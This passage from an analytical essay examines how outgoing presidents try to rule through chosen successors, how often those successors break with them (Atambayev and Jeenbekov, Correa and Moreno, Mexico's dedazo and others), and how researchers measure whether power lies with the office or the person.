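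Jeenbekov's supporters split the party, the SDPK, by setting up a movement called "SDPK Without Atambayev". In April 2019 parliament passed a law stripping former presidents of their immunity and state support if they stayed in party politics. Umarov sees the law as an offer of a peaceful way out. Atambayev formally left the party but went on organising rallies, and in June parliament took away his immunity. He then ignored three summonses from investigators. In August special forces stormed his house in the village of Koi-Tash, where armed supporters had gathered. One officer died, and Atambayev surrendered on the second day.

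Jeenbekov won because he could appoint and dismiss the heads of the security services. Atambayev had weakened the presidency on paper but left it this power. In *A Bloody Raid Shows Why Post-Soviet Leaders Hate to Hand Off Power*, Bershidsky (2019) noted during the siege that the army, police and special forces were still on Jeenbekov's side. He argues that such agencies serve whoever is in charge, so a departing president can't get a credible promise of safety. He adds that former presidents in Russia and Ukraine have usually protected themselves by keeping out of their successors' way.

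Another uprising forced Jeenbekov to resign in October 2020. The crowds freed Atambayev, but the new authorities soon detained him again. They let him go to Spain for medical treatment in 2023. On 3 June 2025 a court in Bishkek convicted him in his absence, along with 13 others, over the events at Koi-Tash, as The Diplomat (2025) reported. Asia-Plus' *Where are Kyrgyzstan’s former presidents now?* gives his sentence as 11 years and 3 months.

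On 8 October 2026 a court sentenced Atambayev's son Kadyr to four years in prison and Temirlan Sultanbekov, who leads the Social Democrats, to seven, over an alleged plot to seize power, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyzstan Court Jails Kadyr Atambayev and Temirlan Sultanbekov* (2026). Both deny it, and the court held the trial behind closed doors. President Sadyr Japarov, who replaced Jeenbekov, is seeking a second term in January 2027. Atambayev did not choose Japarov, so the convictions are separate from Jeenbekov's betrayal, but they show that a patron who loses to his successor may also be vulnerable under later presidents.

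### Correa and Moreno in Ecuador

Ecuador's 2008 constitution allowed a president one re-election, and Correa, in power since January 2007, had used his by 2013. In December 2015 his party's majority in the National Assembly abolished the limit, but a transitional clause delayed the change until May 2017, so Correa couldn't run in the February 2017 election but could run in 2021.

Correa backed Lenín Moreno, who had been his vice-president until 2013. Jorge Glas, the sitting vice-president, ran for re-election on Moreno's ticket, which gave Correa a close and loyal ally next in line for the presidency. Moreno won the run-off with 51 percent of the vote and took office on 24 May 2017.

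Moreno soon complained that Correa had left much more debt than he had admitted. He also began talking to politicians and media owners whom Correa had fought for years. In early August Glas attacked him in an open letter. A president of Ecuador can't dismiss an elected vice-president but does assign his duties, so the next day Moreno took away all of Glas's by decree. Prosecutors were already investigating Glas over bribes from Odebrecht, a Brazilian construction company. Glas went to jail in October, and in December a court sentenced him to six years.

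Correa's supporters in the party leadership tried to depose Moreno as party president that autumn, but the courts and the electoral authorities sided with Moreno. Roughly 30 of the party's 74 legislators stayed loyal to Correa. Moreno bypassed them by calling a referendum, which he decreed before the Constitutional Court had ruled on his questions. On 4 February 2018 about 64 percent of voters restored the limit of one re-election. The new rule also covered people who had already served twice, so Correa could no longer return to the presidency. Voters also approved a temporary council, which replaced many officials from Correa's time, including the judges of the Constitutional Court.

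Moreno won this contest because he could call a referendum, which let him change the constitution without winning over Correa's legislators. Correa's right to return in 2021 should have helped him keep officials loyal, but it also meant that Moreno had to act before then, and he removed that right in less than nine months.

In July 2018 a judge ordered the arrest of Correa, who had moved to Belgium. Two years later a court sentenced him in his absence to eight years in prison for bribery, which kept him off the ballot in 2021. Correa calls the cases political persecution. Moreno, by then deeply unpopular, did not run for a second term, so wanting to keep the presidency probably can't explain everything he did to Correa.

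### Muluzi and Mutharika in Malawi

Malawi's constitution lets a president serve at most two consecutive five-year terms, and Muluzi's second ended in May 2004. His supporters first tried to abolish the limit, but in July 2002 their bill fell three votes short of the required two-thirds majority in parliament. A later attempt to allow a third term also failed.

Muluzi then picked Bingu wa Mutharika, an economist who had run against him in 1999 and won less than 1 percent of the vote. The choice offended senior members of Muluzi's party, the United Democratic Front (UDF), and some left. Muluzi stayed on as party chairman. Mutharika, who had almost no following of his own, won the presidency in May 2004 with about 36 percent of the vote.

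Like Jeenbekov, Mutharika launched a campaign against corruption that soon reached people close to his patron. In February 2005 he resigned from the UDF, accused it of obstructing the campaign, and founded the Democratic Progressive Party.

Mutharika kept the presidency after leaving the UDF, the party that had won it for him, because Malawi's president doesn't need a parliamentary majority to stay in office. In a parliamentary system, the UDF could have tried to replace him as prime minister. He then used his power over government jobs to build a new party, and dozens of legislators from the UDF and elsewhere joined him. The UDF argued that the defectors should lose their seats under a constitutional rule against changing parties, and the dispute was in the courts for years. The UDF also worked with the largest opposition party to try to impeach Mutharika. A court suspended the impeachment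 in October 2005, and the UDF later dropped it.

Police arrested Muluzi for corruption in July 2006, though prosecutors quickly dropped those charges. He tried to run again in 2009. The constitution's limit on "consecutive" terms seemed to allow it, but the electoral commission rejected his candidacy, and a court upheld the decision days before the election. Mutharika won with about 66 percent of the vote. Muluzi had probably relied too much on Mutharika's weakness in 2004. Mutharika was easy to install because he had no party of his own, but the presidency gave him the means to create one.

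### A successor who lost, and breaks without a term limit

Leonardo Argüello of Nicaragua turned on his patron faster than any of the other presidents discussed here, and lost the office as a result. Anastasio Somoza García had been president since 1937 and commanded the National Guard, which served as both army and police. The constitution barred his re-election, and he dropped his plans to change it after protests at home and pressure from the United States. In February 1947 he had Argüello, a politician in his seventies, elected by fraud, but kept command of the Guard himself.

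Argüello took office on 1 May. He refused to follow instructions, transferred several of Somoza's officers and then told Somoza to leave the country. The Guard overthrew him after 26 days. Congress declared him unfit to govern and installed a provisional president who suited Somoza. Argüello had legal authority over the Guard, as Jeenbekov had over his special forces. But Somoza had promoted the Guard's officers for more than a decade, and few of them can have expected an elderly civilian to win. In terms of the invented example earlier, Argüello defected before he had replaced enough officers.

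In Colombia, Juan Manuel Santos broke with Álvaro Uribe without a purge. Uribe had to leave office in 2010 after the Constitutional Court blocked his plan for a third term. Santos, his former defence minister, ran as the candidate of continuity and won with 69 percent of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santos' challenges in Colombia* (2010). He then brought some of Uribe's critics into the cabinet, repaired relations with Venezuela and, in 2012, opened peace talks with the FARC guerrillas. The president was responsible for foreign policy and peace talks, so Uribe could only oppose them from outside. He founded a new party, whose candidate lost to Santos in 2014. Uribe probably never had a proxy in mind, since Santos came from a powerful political family and Uribe had at first preferred a younger minister.

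José Eduardo dos Santos of Angola retired as president in 2017, though no term limit required it. Versteeg and colleagues point out that the 2010 constitution had restarted his count, and that he served only one of the two terms it allowed him. He stayed on as head of the ruling party. Shortly before he left the presidency, parliament passed a law to stop the next president from replacing the heads of the army, police and intelligence services for eight years. João Lourenço, his former defence minister, became president that September. By the end of November, Lourenço had replaced the police chief and the head of military intelligence despite the law, and had dismissed dos Santos's daughter Isabel from the state oil company. The law was meant to remove the power that Jeenbekov used in Kyrgyzstan, but nobody was in a position to enforce it against a sitting president.

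Evo Morales of Bolivia had already evaded his term limit when he resigned in November 2019, after a disputed election, weeks of protest and a call from the army to step down. From exile, he chose his former economy minister, Luis Arce, as his party's next candidate. Arce won in 2020 with 55 percent of the vote. The two then fought over who would run in 2025, and the courts excluded Morales and gave control of the party to Arce's faction. Morales accused Arce of directing the judges. Arce was too unpopular to benefit from the rulings. He withdrew from the race, and the party collapsed in the election.

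Rodrigo Paz, president since November 2025, comes from neither camp. Arce and Morales both now face prosecution. Arce has been in pre-trial detention since December 2025 in a case about a state fund for Indigenous communities. In June 2026 a court extended his detention by five months, according to El Deber's *Justicia amplía detención preventiva del expresidente Luis Arce a cinco meses*. On 6 October he testified at the trial of the former army commander who led an armed uprising against his government in 2024 (ABC Color's *Expresidente Arce declara en juicio por el caso del alzamiento armado* (2026)). Prosecutors in Santa Cruz ordered Morales's arrest in late July over 53 days of road blockades, according to MercoPress's *Bolivia issues arrest order against Morales over May and June road blockades* (2026).

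| Patron and successor | Did a term limit end the patron's presidency? | Time in office before the open break | What did most to decide the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atambayev and Jeenbekov | Yes | 4 months | The president's control of the security services |
| Correa and Moreno | Yes | 10 weeks | The president's power to call a referendum |
| Muluzi and Mutharika | Yes | 8 months | The president's power over government jobs |
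| Somoza and Argüello | Yes | Under 4 weeks | The patron's command of the National Guard |
| Uribe and Santos | Yes | Gradual | The president's control of foreign policy and peace talks |
| Dos Santos and Lourenço | No | 7 weeks | The president's dismissals |
| Morales and Arce | No | Gradual | Court rulings on the party and on re-election |

Five of these seven successors broke with their patrons within nine months. This is surprising because Hale's work on how long presidents need to bring elite networks into line suggested that a proxy would be easiest to control at the start. Perhaps a new president can beat one former president with a few appointments, even though dominating a whole country takes years. People may also remember early breaks better than later ones.

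### Moi's candidate never got the chance

Uhuru Kenyatta, Moi's chosen successor, lost Kenya's 2002 election, so he never had the chance to obey or betray Moi as president, though the election is often grouped with these cases. Versteeg and colleagues note that Kenyatta was no longer allied with Moi when he won the presidency in 2013. By then he had spent ten years building a career without Moi's help, so the end of their alliance doesn't tell us how he would have behaved as president in 2003.

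Moi failed for a different reason from Atambayev, who chose a successor who could win and then couldn't control him. Moi put more weight on control, but he dismissed his vice-president in the quarrel over the succession and split the party he needed to win the election.

### How often chosen successors turn

A list of famous cases overstates how often successors turn on their patrons, because a successor who jails his patron makes international news, while one who takes instructions by telephone may leave no public record. Latinoamérica21 argues that presidencies under an ex-president's tutelage generally lead to conflicts over who holds power. That may be true, but commentators are least likely to notice the arrangements that produce no conflict.

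McKie's *Comparative Continuismo* counts 207 presidents in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Asia who reached the end of their terms after their countries adopted or restored limits. About 145 of them, or 70 percent, stepped down. If only one in five of those left a chosen ally in office, that would make nearly thirty such successions, several times the number of well-known breaks. Nobody seems to have published the real proportion or tracked what all the chosen successors did.

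The census by Versteeg and colleagues doesn't fill this gap. It describes five attempts to rule through a successor but leaves out the Kyrgyz, Ecuadorian and Malawian handovers, which all fall within its period. Adding these three would make the strategy's record look worse, but it would be unfair to add them without also adding the obedient successors the census may have missed.

Researchers know little about the causes either. Abishev, Kurmanov and Sabitov conclude in *Authoritarian succession, rules, and conflicts* (2024) that existing research can't explain why some authoritarian successions go as planned while others end in violence. The political scientist Edward Lemon says in ReForum's *What Can Putin Learn From Central Asian Autocrats?* that scholars haven't really studied how dual rule affects a successor's ability to abandon the old leader's policies.

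South America offers a small sample, originally compiled for a different purpose. *The Curse of the Ex-Presidents*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, counts at least seven South American presidents since 2007 who won thanks to a predecessor's backing. It names Cristina Fernández de Kirchner and Alberto Fernández in Argentina, Santos and Iván Duque in Colombia, Dilma Rousseff in Brazil, Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and Moreno. Adding Arce makes eight. Maduro's patron, Hugo Chávez, died before Maduro's election, which leaves seven successors who could have turned on a living patron.

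Santos, Moreno and Arce clearly turned against the leaders who chose them. Alberto Fernández quarrelled openly with Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, his patron and vice-president, but never pushed her out. Cristina herself, Rousseff and Duque stayed on good terms with their patrons. So three of the seven broke with their patrons, or four if Alberto Fernández is counted. That is a lot, but the sample is tiny and comes from countries with competitive elections. It also mixes patrons who were just leaving the presidency with others who had left it years earlier.

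A successor can stay on good terms with his patron without obeying him. In Armenia, Robert Kocharyan reached his limit of two consecutive terms in 2008 and handed over to his ally Serzh Sargsyan. Kocharyan faced criminal charges only after protests drove Sargsyan from power in 2018. But Kocharyan had largely left politics for business, and Sargsyan seems to have governed independently. A study that counted only public breaks would classify Sargsyan as loyal, even though Kocharyan had apparently stopped giving orders.

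## What a term limit still changes when the leader picks the successor

A term limit still constrains a president who plans to go on giving orders through an ally. The ally must win an election and then obey the president afterwards, and many chosen successors lose the election.

### Elections without the incumbent

The best-known figures come from Maltz (2007), in *The Case for Presidential Term Limits*, who studied elections between 1992 and 2006 in 92 countries with presidents. Slightly fewer than half of the regimes in the sample were democracies. Presidents who ran for re-election won 93 percent of the time, but candidates from an outgoing president's party won only 52 percent. (Dixon and Landau, in *Constitutional End Games*, present these rates as African, but their own footnote describes a worldwide sample.)

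*African Elections as Vehicles for Change* (Cheeseman 2010) found that opposition parties in Africa were almost four times as likely to win when the sitting president did not stand. The difference was much smaller in Africa's more democratic countries, where the opposition won 36 percent of the time against incumbents and 50 percent against successors.

Results from more recent elections are mixed. In 2024, term limits kept the presidents of Ghana and Senegal off the ballot, and their parties' candidates lost. Mozambique's president had also reached his limit, but his party's candidate won. The Nordic Africa Institute (2025) lists that election among those in which governing parties escaped accountability. Botswana's president ran himself that year and lost. In Mexico, López Obrador's chosen successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, won easily, and VOA noted that hers was one of the few governing parties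 worldwide to do well that year.

Tsubura adds, however, that no dominant party in Africa has lost an election in which the incumbent did not stand. This claim depends on which parties count as dominant. KANU governed Kenya for almost forty years before it lost in 2002, so Tsubura's definition presumably excludes it. Still, a patron whose party nobody can beat has much less to fear from the election than Moi had.

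### How much of the gap is selection

These comparisons don't show what would have happened if the same president had run again. Popular presidents can more easily get the constitution changed and run again, so those who have to find a successor are more often unpopular. Presidents who expect to lose may also decline to run, which raises the success rate of those who do. Successors usually run after their party has had two terms in power, when voters may be tired of it, whereas many incumbents run after one.

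Presidents more often get rid of the limit where elections are least fair, so incumbents run more often in places where the opposition could hardly win anyway. This probably helps explain why Cheeseman finds a gap of only 14 points among the more democratic countries, while Maltz finds one of 41.

*The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) has the newest data, covering 3,021 national elections from 1945 to 2023. It compares candidates who barely won with those who barely lost. The two groups should be about equally popular, so a later difference between them should come from holding office. Narrow winners of presidential elections were 10 percentage points more likely than narrow losers to be president six months after the term was due to end. This result is only marginally significant, and the advantage had largely disappeared a year later.

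This method removes much of the selection problem, but Descamps and colleagues use it to estimate the value of having won, not the effect of a term limit. Their main results don't separate presidents who could run again from those at a limit. A president who barely won is also a poor guide to someone as dominant as Putin. Still, the small average effect is a good reason not to treat Maltz's 41 points as the effect of a term limit.

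Their results for parties vary widely by region. In Africa, a narrow victory made a party 42 percentage points more likely to hold power after the scheduled end of the term, but in Latin America it seems to have made the party less likely to do so. They also find that in less democratic countries the advantage comes mainly from unfair or postponed elections. A president can also use these methods to help a successor, if officials still cooperate.

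The limit itself may also weaken a party. In *The Incumbency Curse*, Klašnja and Titiunik (2017) studied close mayoral elections in Brazil between 1996 and 2012 and found that winning the office made a party lose many votes later. They argue that mayors who can't run again and have only weak ties to their party have little reason to protect its reputation.

Kenya suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation. Moi was already unpopular when he won in 1992 and 1997, each time with well under half the vote against a divided opposition. The 2002 split in KANU over Kenyatta's candidacy, which helped the opposition unite, probably would not have happened if Moi had been able to run again. Croatia, Maltz's other main example, is less useful. President Franjo Tudjman died in office in December 1999, so his party's defeat in the next presidential election is better evidence of the effect of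 losing a leader than of the effect of term limits.

### Mexico's presidents after Cárdenas

Mexico between 1940 and 2000 is the strongest evidence that a term limit can matter even when leaders choose their successors. Every six years, the president picked the next candidate of the ruling party, known from 1946 as the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). Mexicans called this the *dedazo*, the tap of the finger. The president normally chose a cabinet minister, and the party then rigged the election if necessary, according to The American Prospect. The chosen candidate won every election from 1940 to 1994, yet no outgoing president ruled through his successor.

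Americas Quarterly's *In Mexico, the Presidential “Dedazo” Is Weaker Than It Seems* traces Mexico's succession rule to Cárdenas's expulsion of Calles. From then on, a president could choose his successor on condition that he gave up power when he left office. His choice was also constrained. Cárdenas would have preferred the left-wing Francisco Múgica in 1940, but business interests and state governors pushed for someone more conservative, and he settled on Manuel Ávila Camacho.

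The new president often changed course. Luis Echeverría chose José López Portillo in 1975, and Sanderson (2011), in *Presidential Succession and Political Rationality in Mexico*, describes how López Portillo replaced Echeverría's populism with a more conservative policy financed by oil. The oil boom would have tempted any president to change course, so this is weak evidence about who was in charge. López Portillo's decision to send Echeverría abroad as an ambassador in 1977 is better evidence. In 1995 the government of Ernesto Zedillo, whom Carlos Salinas had chosen as his successor, arrested Salinas's brother, and Salinas soon left the country.

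Several things made the transfer of power hold:

- The president controlled the party. Calles had dominated it without being president, but after 1935 its leadership changed with the presidency, so a former president had no nominations to offer.
- Almost everyone needed a new job. Term limits covered governors and members of Congress too, so ambitious politicians depended on the new president for their next post.
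- The old president could never return. Officials had no reason to fear his revenge in six years' time.
- Leaving was usually safe. Most former presidents kept their freedom and fortunes if they stayed out of politics.
- The next group of politicians wanted their turn. When supporters of Miguel Alemán explored a second term for him around 1950, Cárdenas and other leading politicians opposed it.

These conditions strengthened one another. Politicians expected the new president to win any fight with the old one, so they sided with him early, and hardly any former president thought the fight worth starting. A former president could still have influence. Cárdenas served as Ávila Camacho's defence minister from 1942 to 1945, but the president could dismiss him at any time.

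It is hard to say how much of this was due to the term limit, because Mexico restored its ban on re-election in 1933 and the president took control of the party only two years later. The limit can't have been enough alone, because Calles dominated presidents whom he could not legally replace. But it set the date on which the president's powers passed to someone else. Without it, Alemán might well have kept both the party and the presidency.

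The limit did not make Mexico democratic, since the same party held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Querubin found something similar in the Philippines, where term limits ended individual politicians' careers more reliably than they removed political families from power.

The *dedazo* stopped working once elections became competitive. According to Latinoamérica 21's *The New Unwritten Rules of Presidential Succession in Mexico*, Zedillo's candidate lost the 2000 election to Vicente Fox, and the next two presidents could not get their favourites nominated. Enrique Peña Nieto's candidate was nominated but lost to López Obrador in 2018. Sheinbaum was therefore the first preferred successor to win in thirty years.

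### Should a former president be allowed to return?

Most countries with presidential term limits permanently bar presidents from holding the office again once they reach the limit. In 2019, by Dixon and Landau's count, 57 percent of presidential and semi-presidential systems did so after two terms and another 8 percent after one. About 15 percent barred only consecutive terms, and the rest had no limit or an ambiguous one.

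Dixon and Landau defend a ban on consecutive terms, even though it can encourage presidents to install placeholders, because they think a lifetime ban creates an "end game" problem. A president in his last permitted term can't win another election by obeying the rules, so he has little to lose by breaking them. If he may return later, breaking them could damage his chances. This should matter most to young presidents, who have time to wait.

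They also expect the leader's absence to weaken him, because rivals can build a following and voters discover that they can manage without him. The political scientists Javier Corrales and Michael Penfold found that sitting presidents in Latin America won between 83 and 90 percent of their re-election bids from 1998 to 2006, while former presidents won only 40 percent, no better than other major candidates.

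John Carey, another political scientist, argues that if a country limits its presidents' terms, it should bar them permanently from returning to office. A leader who plans to return has reason to undermine anyone in his own party who might replace him. Dixon and Landau accept that this incentive exists. Officials also have a reason to keep obeying a patron who can return on a known date, as they had in Russia, where Putin could run again in 2012.

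| Leader | Ban | What the leader did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, Russia, 2008 | Consecutive terms | Left and became prime minister | Returned in 2012 |
| Lula, Brazil, 2010 | Consecutive terms | Left and backed Dilma Rousseff | Returned in 2023 |
| Martinelli, Panama, 2014 | Return only after two terms out | Tried to change the rule, then left | His candidate lost |
| Correa, Ecuador, 2017 | Could run again in 2021 | Left and backed Moreno | Moreno's referendum barred him |
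| Bukele, El Salvador, 2021 | Consecutive terms | Stayed, after friendly judges let him run | Congress abolished the limit in 2025 |
| Uribe, Colombia, 2010 | Lifetime, after two terms | Tried to stay, but a court stopped him | His successor broke with him |

The record is mixed on whether leaders comply more readily with a term limit when they can pick their successor. Correa was in his early fifties and had a majority willing to change the constitution, so the prospect of returning probably helped persuade him to leave. Putin also left when he could have stayed, but instead of leaving a second time, he had the constitution amended in 2020 to reset his terms. The same amendment made Russia's limit a lifetime one for his successors.

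Nayib Bukele is a difficult case for Dixon and Landau. He was 40 when the judges ruled in his favour, so he could easily have waited out a term and run again. Dixon and Landau allow that a very popular president may prefer to stay while he is sure of winning, but those are the presidents a term limit is most needed to remove. They also mention that Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia barred consecutive terms until Chávez, Correa and Morales brought in new constitutions that allowed two in a row. These constitutions had wider aims, as Dixon and Landau say, but all three presidents benefited. Dixon and Landau's claim that Brazil has seen no attempt to loosen its limit is wrong, because a 1997 amendment let Fernando Henrique Cardoso run for a second consecutive term.

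Their evidence that a gap helps rivals is somewhat better, though not all of it concerns temporary bans. Santos built his own following in Colombia while a lifetime ban kept Uribe out. In Ecuador, the temporary exit gave Moreno his chance, but he used it to impose a permanent ban. The clearest case is Panama, where Ricardo Martinelli backed a former minister for president in 2014, with his own wife as running mate, and they lost to his estranged vice-president, Juan Carlos Varela. Martinelli tried to return in 2024, after the required two terms out of office. A criminal conviction disqualified him, but his replacement on the ticket, José Raúl Mulino, won.

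In Russia, Putin's time out of the presidency did little for rivals because he spent it as prime minister and party chairman. Dixon and Landau would therefore temporarily bar former presidents from other important posts, possibly including the leadership of their party, and bar close relatives, but not political allies, from succeeding them. These are sensible rules against placeholders, but they also make leaving office less attractive, which weakens the main reason for making a term limit temporary. Dixon and Landau also suggest prestigious international jobs for former presidents, but these would probably not have tempted Putin.

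Dixon and Landau say their cases are not a proper test, and temporary bans are too rare for a convincing test. A temporary ban makes most sense where a president could easily abolish a lifetime one. A lifetime ban seems the better choice where courts or rival politicians can enforce it, as in Colombia in 2010 and Mexico for most of the twentieth century, because nobody has to worry about the old president's return.

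### What a cap costs the leader

A very rough calculation suggests that ruling through a successor is riskier than trying to amend the term limit. If a chosen successor wins 52 percent of the time, as in Maltz's data, and four in seven winners stay on good terms with the patron, as in the small South American sample, the patron gets a friendly president about 30 percent of the time. By comparison, about 60 percent of the attempts to amend the limit in Versteeg and colleagues' census succeeded. The 30 percent estimate may be too high, because a friendly president may still ignore the patron's instructions, or too low for a patron who can rig the election.

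Staying in office by evading the limit carries its own risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that 72 percent of Africans support presidential term limits, and that five of the eight African countries with coups since 2015 had leaders who had evaded them. Evasion may have provoked some of these coups, but it is also common in countries where coups are likely for other reasons. One of the five is Zimbabwe, where no term limit required Mugabe to leave office in 2017.

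A term limit can make it harder and riskier for leaders to keep power, but it can't guarantee that they lose it. Its effect depends on how much of a leader's power belongs to the office. Mexican presidents after Cárdenas lost control of the party, appointments and the army all at once when their terms ended. Putin kept a party and a government when he left the presidency, so the limit reduced his power much less.

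## Measuring who holds power apart from who holds office

It is hard to measure how much of a leader's power belongs to the office, because the most powerful person usually takes the most powerful post. Ministers who do whatever the president wants may be obeying the presidency or the person who holds it.

Baturo and Elkink (2017), in *On the Importance of Personal Sources of Power in Politics*, use two Roman terms for this distinction. *Potestas* was the legal power of an office, and *auctoritas* was the influence a person had regardless of office. To separate the two, a researcher would ideally know a person's total influence, how much influence the post gives to anyone who holds it, and the person's own standing. The law gives a rough idea of the post's influence, but the other two leave few records.

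This may be why political scientists mostly study institutions. Baturo and Elkink reviewed 581 articles published in four leading journals between 2015 and early 2017. They classed 38 percent as mainly about formal institutions and less than 4 percent as about informal matters such as patronage and factions.

### Naming the effective leader

The simplest method is to read each country's history and record who was really in charge. The best-known result is Archigos, a dataset of leaders in 188 countries since 1875, which Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza describe in *Introducing Archigos*. The dataset lists one effective leader per country at a time.

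In most cases they go by the type of government, naming the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one, and generally the party chairman in a communist state. In mixed systems such as France's, they name the president, because the president typically controls foreign policy. They depart from these rules when a strongman steps down but keeps ruling. For example, Rafael Trujillo did not hold the presidency of the Dominican Republic between August 1938 and May 1942, but they treat him as its ruler throughout.

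These rules can point to different leaders for Russia and Mexico. Going by type of government, Medvedev led Russia from 2008 to 2012, and Portes Gil, Ortiz Rubio and Rodríguez led Mexico from 1928 to 1934, but under the exception made for Trujillo, the leaders were Putin and Calles. The choice depends on how completely a coder thinks the patron dominated, and scholars still disagree about that for both countries. Goemans and colleagues publish their reasons in almost 900 pages of case descriptions for *Archigos*, which now runs to the end of 2015.

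They allow only one leader at a time because they consider it a measurement problem that some earlier datasets listed two or more at once. Listing two might have been better for the tandem of Putin and Medvedev, since almost half of Levada's respondents in 2009 thought they shared power equally.

A study's conclusions about term limits may also depend on whom its dataset codes as the leader. If Russia's leader in 2010 is coded as Medvedev, then Putin left power in 2008 as the constitution required, and the case counts as a success for the term limit. If the leader is coded as Putin, he stayed in power after 2008.

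A newer dataset, Political Leaders through Time, separates the head of state from the de facto leader and allows several de facto leaders at once. Coders can also mark an answer as highly uncertain. But the *Codebook* (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tells coders to consider how an office usually works and to ignore particular leaders' strengths and weaknesses. A Russian president usually runs the country, so this rule favours coding Medvedev as the de facto leader. If influence differs between policy areas, coders go by foreign policy, which also favours Medvedev because his clearest victory over Putin was on Libya, while his own tax proposal failed. The codebook also makes it hard to code Calles as a de facto leader, because he held no government office for most of the Maximato.

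The problem also arises outside authoritarian countries, as in Poland. From 2015 Jarosław Kaczyński led the governing party as an ordinary member of parliament, while two of his loyalists served as president and prime minister. Baturo and Elkink report that other EU governments knew they needed his approval. A coder who followed the usual rule for parliamentary systems would name the prime minister, Beata Szydło, as the country's leader.

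Datasets often copy one another's judgments about who held power. The *Political Leaders' Affiliation Database*, for example, covers 1,044 effective leaders as Archigos defines them, according to the catalogue of Princeton University's data service. A large dataset of cabinet ministers since 1966 also takes its leaders from Archigos, except in ten countries. These include Finland since 2000 and Portugal since 1976, presumably because its compilers think the prime minister matters more there. Russia is not one of the ten, so several studies that agree about who ruled it in 2010 may all be relying on the same judgment.

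### How often the nominal leader isn't the real one

The political scientists Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland made a separate dataset that records both the nominal and the effective head of government from 1946 to 2008. Baturo and Elkink used it in *Office or Officeholder?* to count 117 effective rulers who were not the nominal head. These rulers account for 9 percent of all country-years.

The figure is a poor guide to how many leaders rule through proxies. Of the 117 rulers, 57 were general secretaries of ruling parties, typically in communist states, where the party post was openly the top job. Another 23 were "national leaders," who typically held no formal office, 22 were military rulers, eight were prime ministers, and seven held other posts. Excluding the general secretaries, at most 60 of the rulers resemble Calles or Putin, and the count doesn't show how many of them had reached a term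 limit. The data begin in 1946, too late to include Calles, and cover only the first months of the tandem.

Baturo and Mikhaylov add that twenty of the almost two hundred nominal leaders in the data later became effective rulers. One of them, Joaquín Balaguer, was a figurehead president under Trujillo and later governed the Dominican Republic for 22 years. But he rose to power after Trujillo's death, so the twenty are not a count of proxies who betrayed their patrons. The other nominal leaders may have been obedient, or may have tried to take power and failed, as Argüello did in Nicaragua.

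All these codings benefit from hindsight. Someone coding Russia today knows that Putin returned in 2012, but in early 2011 Fortescue, a careful observer, still expected Medvedev to serve a second term. A coder working then might reasonably have given Medvedev more weight.

### Splitting influence into office and person

Suppose experts rate politicians' influence from 1 to 10, and A scores 9 as president while B scores 5 as prime minister. The four-point gap could come from the posts, the people or both. Comparing politicians' scores as they change jobs makes it possible to separate the influence of the post from that of the person without deciding in advance who is in charge.

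Suppose A scores 9 as president and B scores 5 as prime minister. They then swap posts, and both score 7. A lost 2 points by leaving the presidency and B gained 2 by taking it, so the presidency is worth 2 points more than the premiership. A also scores 2 points more than B in either post, which is A's personal advantage. Without the swap, nobody could tell how much of the original 4-point gap came from the office and how much from the person.

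Baturo and Elkink apply this reasoning to hundreds of people at once. Their model is:

score = baseline + office effect + person effect + time trend + error

The office effect is the same for everyone who holds a given kind of post, and the person effect stays with a politician from job to job. The time trend accounts for changes in the whole group's average score, which have no clear political meaning. Education researchers use similar models to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from one set of test results.

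The scores come from a monthly survey that a Russian polling company ran with the newspaper *Nezavisimaya Gazeta*. Around fifty experts rated the influence of leading politicians from 1 to 10, and the newspaper published the average for the top 100. The data cover November 1994 to March 2011 and contain 19,675 monthly scores for 484 people. Baturo and Elkink looked up the post each person held each month and sorted the posts into 48 categories, which range from posts held by one person at a time, such as prime minister, to posts held by many, such as ordinary cabinet minister. For the main estimates they dropped people without a political office, such as businessmen and former politicians, which left 16,562 scores.

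To compare the effects of office and person, the study expresses both in standard deviations, a measure of how much offices or people typically differ. An increase of one standard deviation raises a score by 1.08 points among offices and 0.54 among people, so office matters about twice as much as the person (a ratio of 1.99).

| Data and version of the model | Ratio of office to person | Standard error |
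|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1994–2011 | 1.99 | 0.22 |
| Russia, 1994–2003 | 2.04 | 0.21 |
| Russia, 2004–2011 | 1.49 | 0.19 |
| Russia, 1994–2011, with the influence of each person's patron | 1.87 | 0.22 |
| Russia, 1994–2011, with effects that change steadily over time | 1.18 | 0.14 |
| Russia, 2004–2011, using ranks instead of scores | 1.37 | 0.12 |
| Ukraine, 2003–2013, using ranks | 1.35 | 0.21 |

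*Estimates from Baturo and Elkink.*

The fall from 2.04 to 1.49 fits the common view that power in Russia became more personal under Putin. The two estimates differ by about 1.9 standard errors, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the fall could be due to chance. Even in the later period, the office mattered more than the person.

The ratio describes how much posts and people differ across the political elite. It doesn't mean that any one politician owes two thirds of their power to their post. The share was presumably much lower for Putin as prime minister, and it may have been close to 100% for a little-known minister.

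### How far to trust the ratio

The experts may have given people high scores just for having important titles. If so, office would appear to matter in the model even if it didn't. Baturo and Elkink tested for this and found that scores also responded to approval ratings and media coverage, and apparently even to oil prices in the case of officials responsible for energy. The experts therefore used more than titles, but the test doesn't show how much weight they gave titles. A survey of perceived influence can't settle that, because nobody has true scores to compare it with.

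A more serious problem is that the model holds each person's effect constant. Putin's is the same in 1999, when he was a new prime minister, as in 2010, when he was "national leader", though his standing had grown enormously. The model leaves such changes in the error term, so it underestimates how much people matter. When Baturo and Elkink let the effects of people and offices rise or fall steadily over time, the ratio dropped to 1.18 (standard error 0.14), which is not clearly above 1. They warn that this version of the ratio is hard to interpret because it leaves out the trends themselves, but they accept that a broader idea of personal influence would make the person count for more. The figure of two is therefore best read as an upper estimate that applies to fixed traits such as education, skill and earlier career.

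The model also adds the effects of office and person, which assumes that a post is worth the same to everyone. In the invented example, suppose A still scores 9 after becoming prime minister, and B rises only to 7 as president. The presidency is then worth no more than the premiership to A, but 2 points more to B. The model would estimate the difference as the average, 1 point, and treat the rest as error. This would hide the fact that the premiership is worth more when A holds it, perhaps because A brings a party along.

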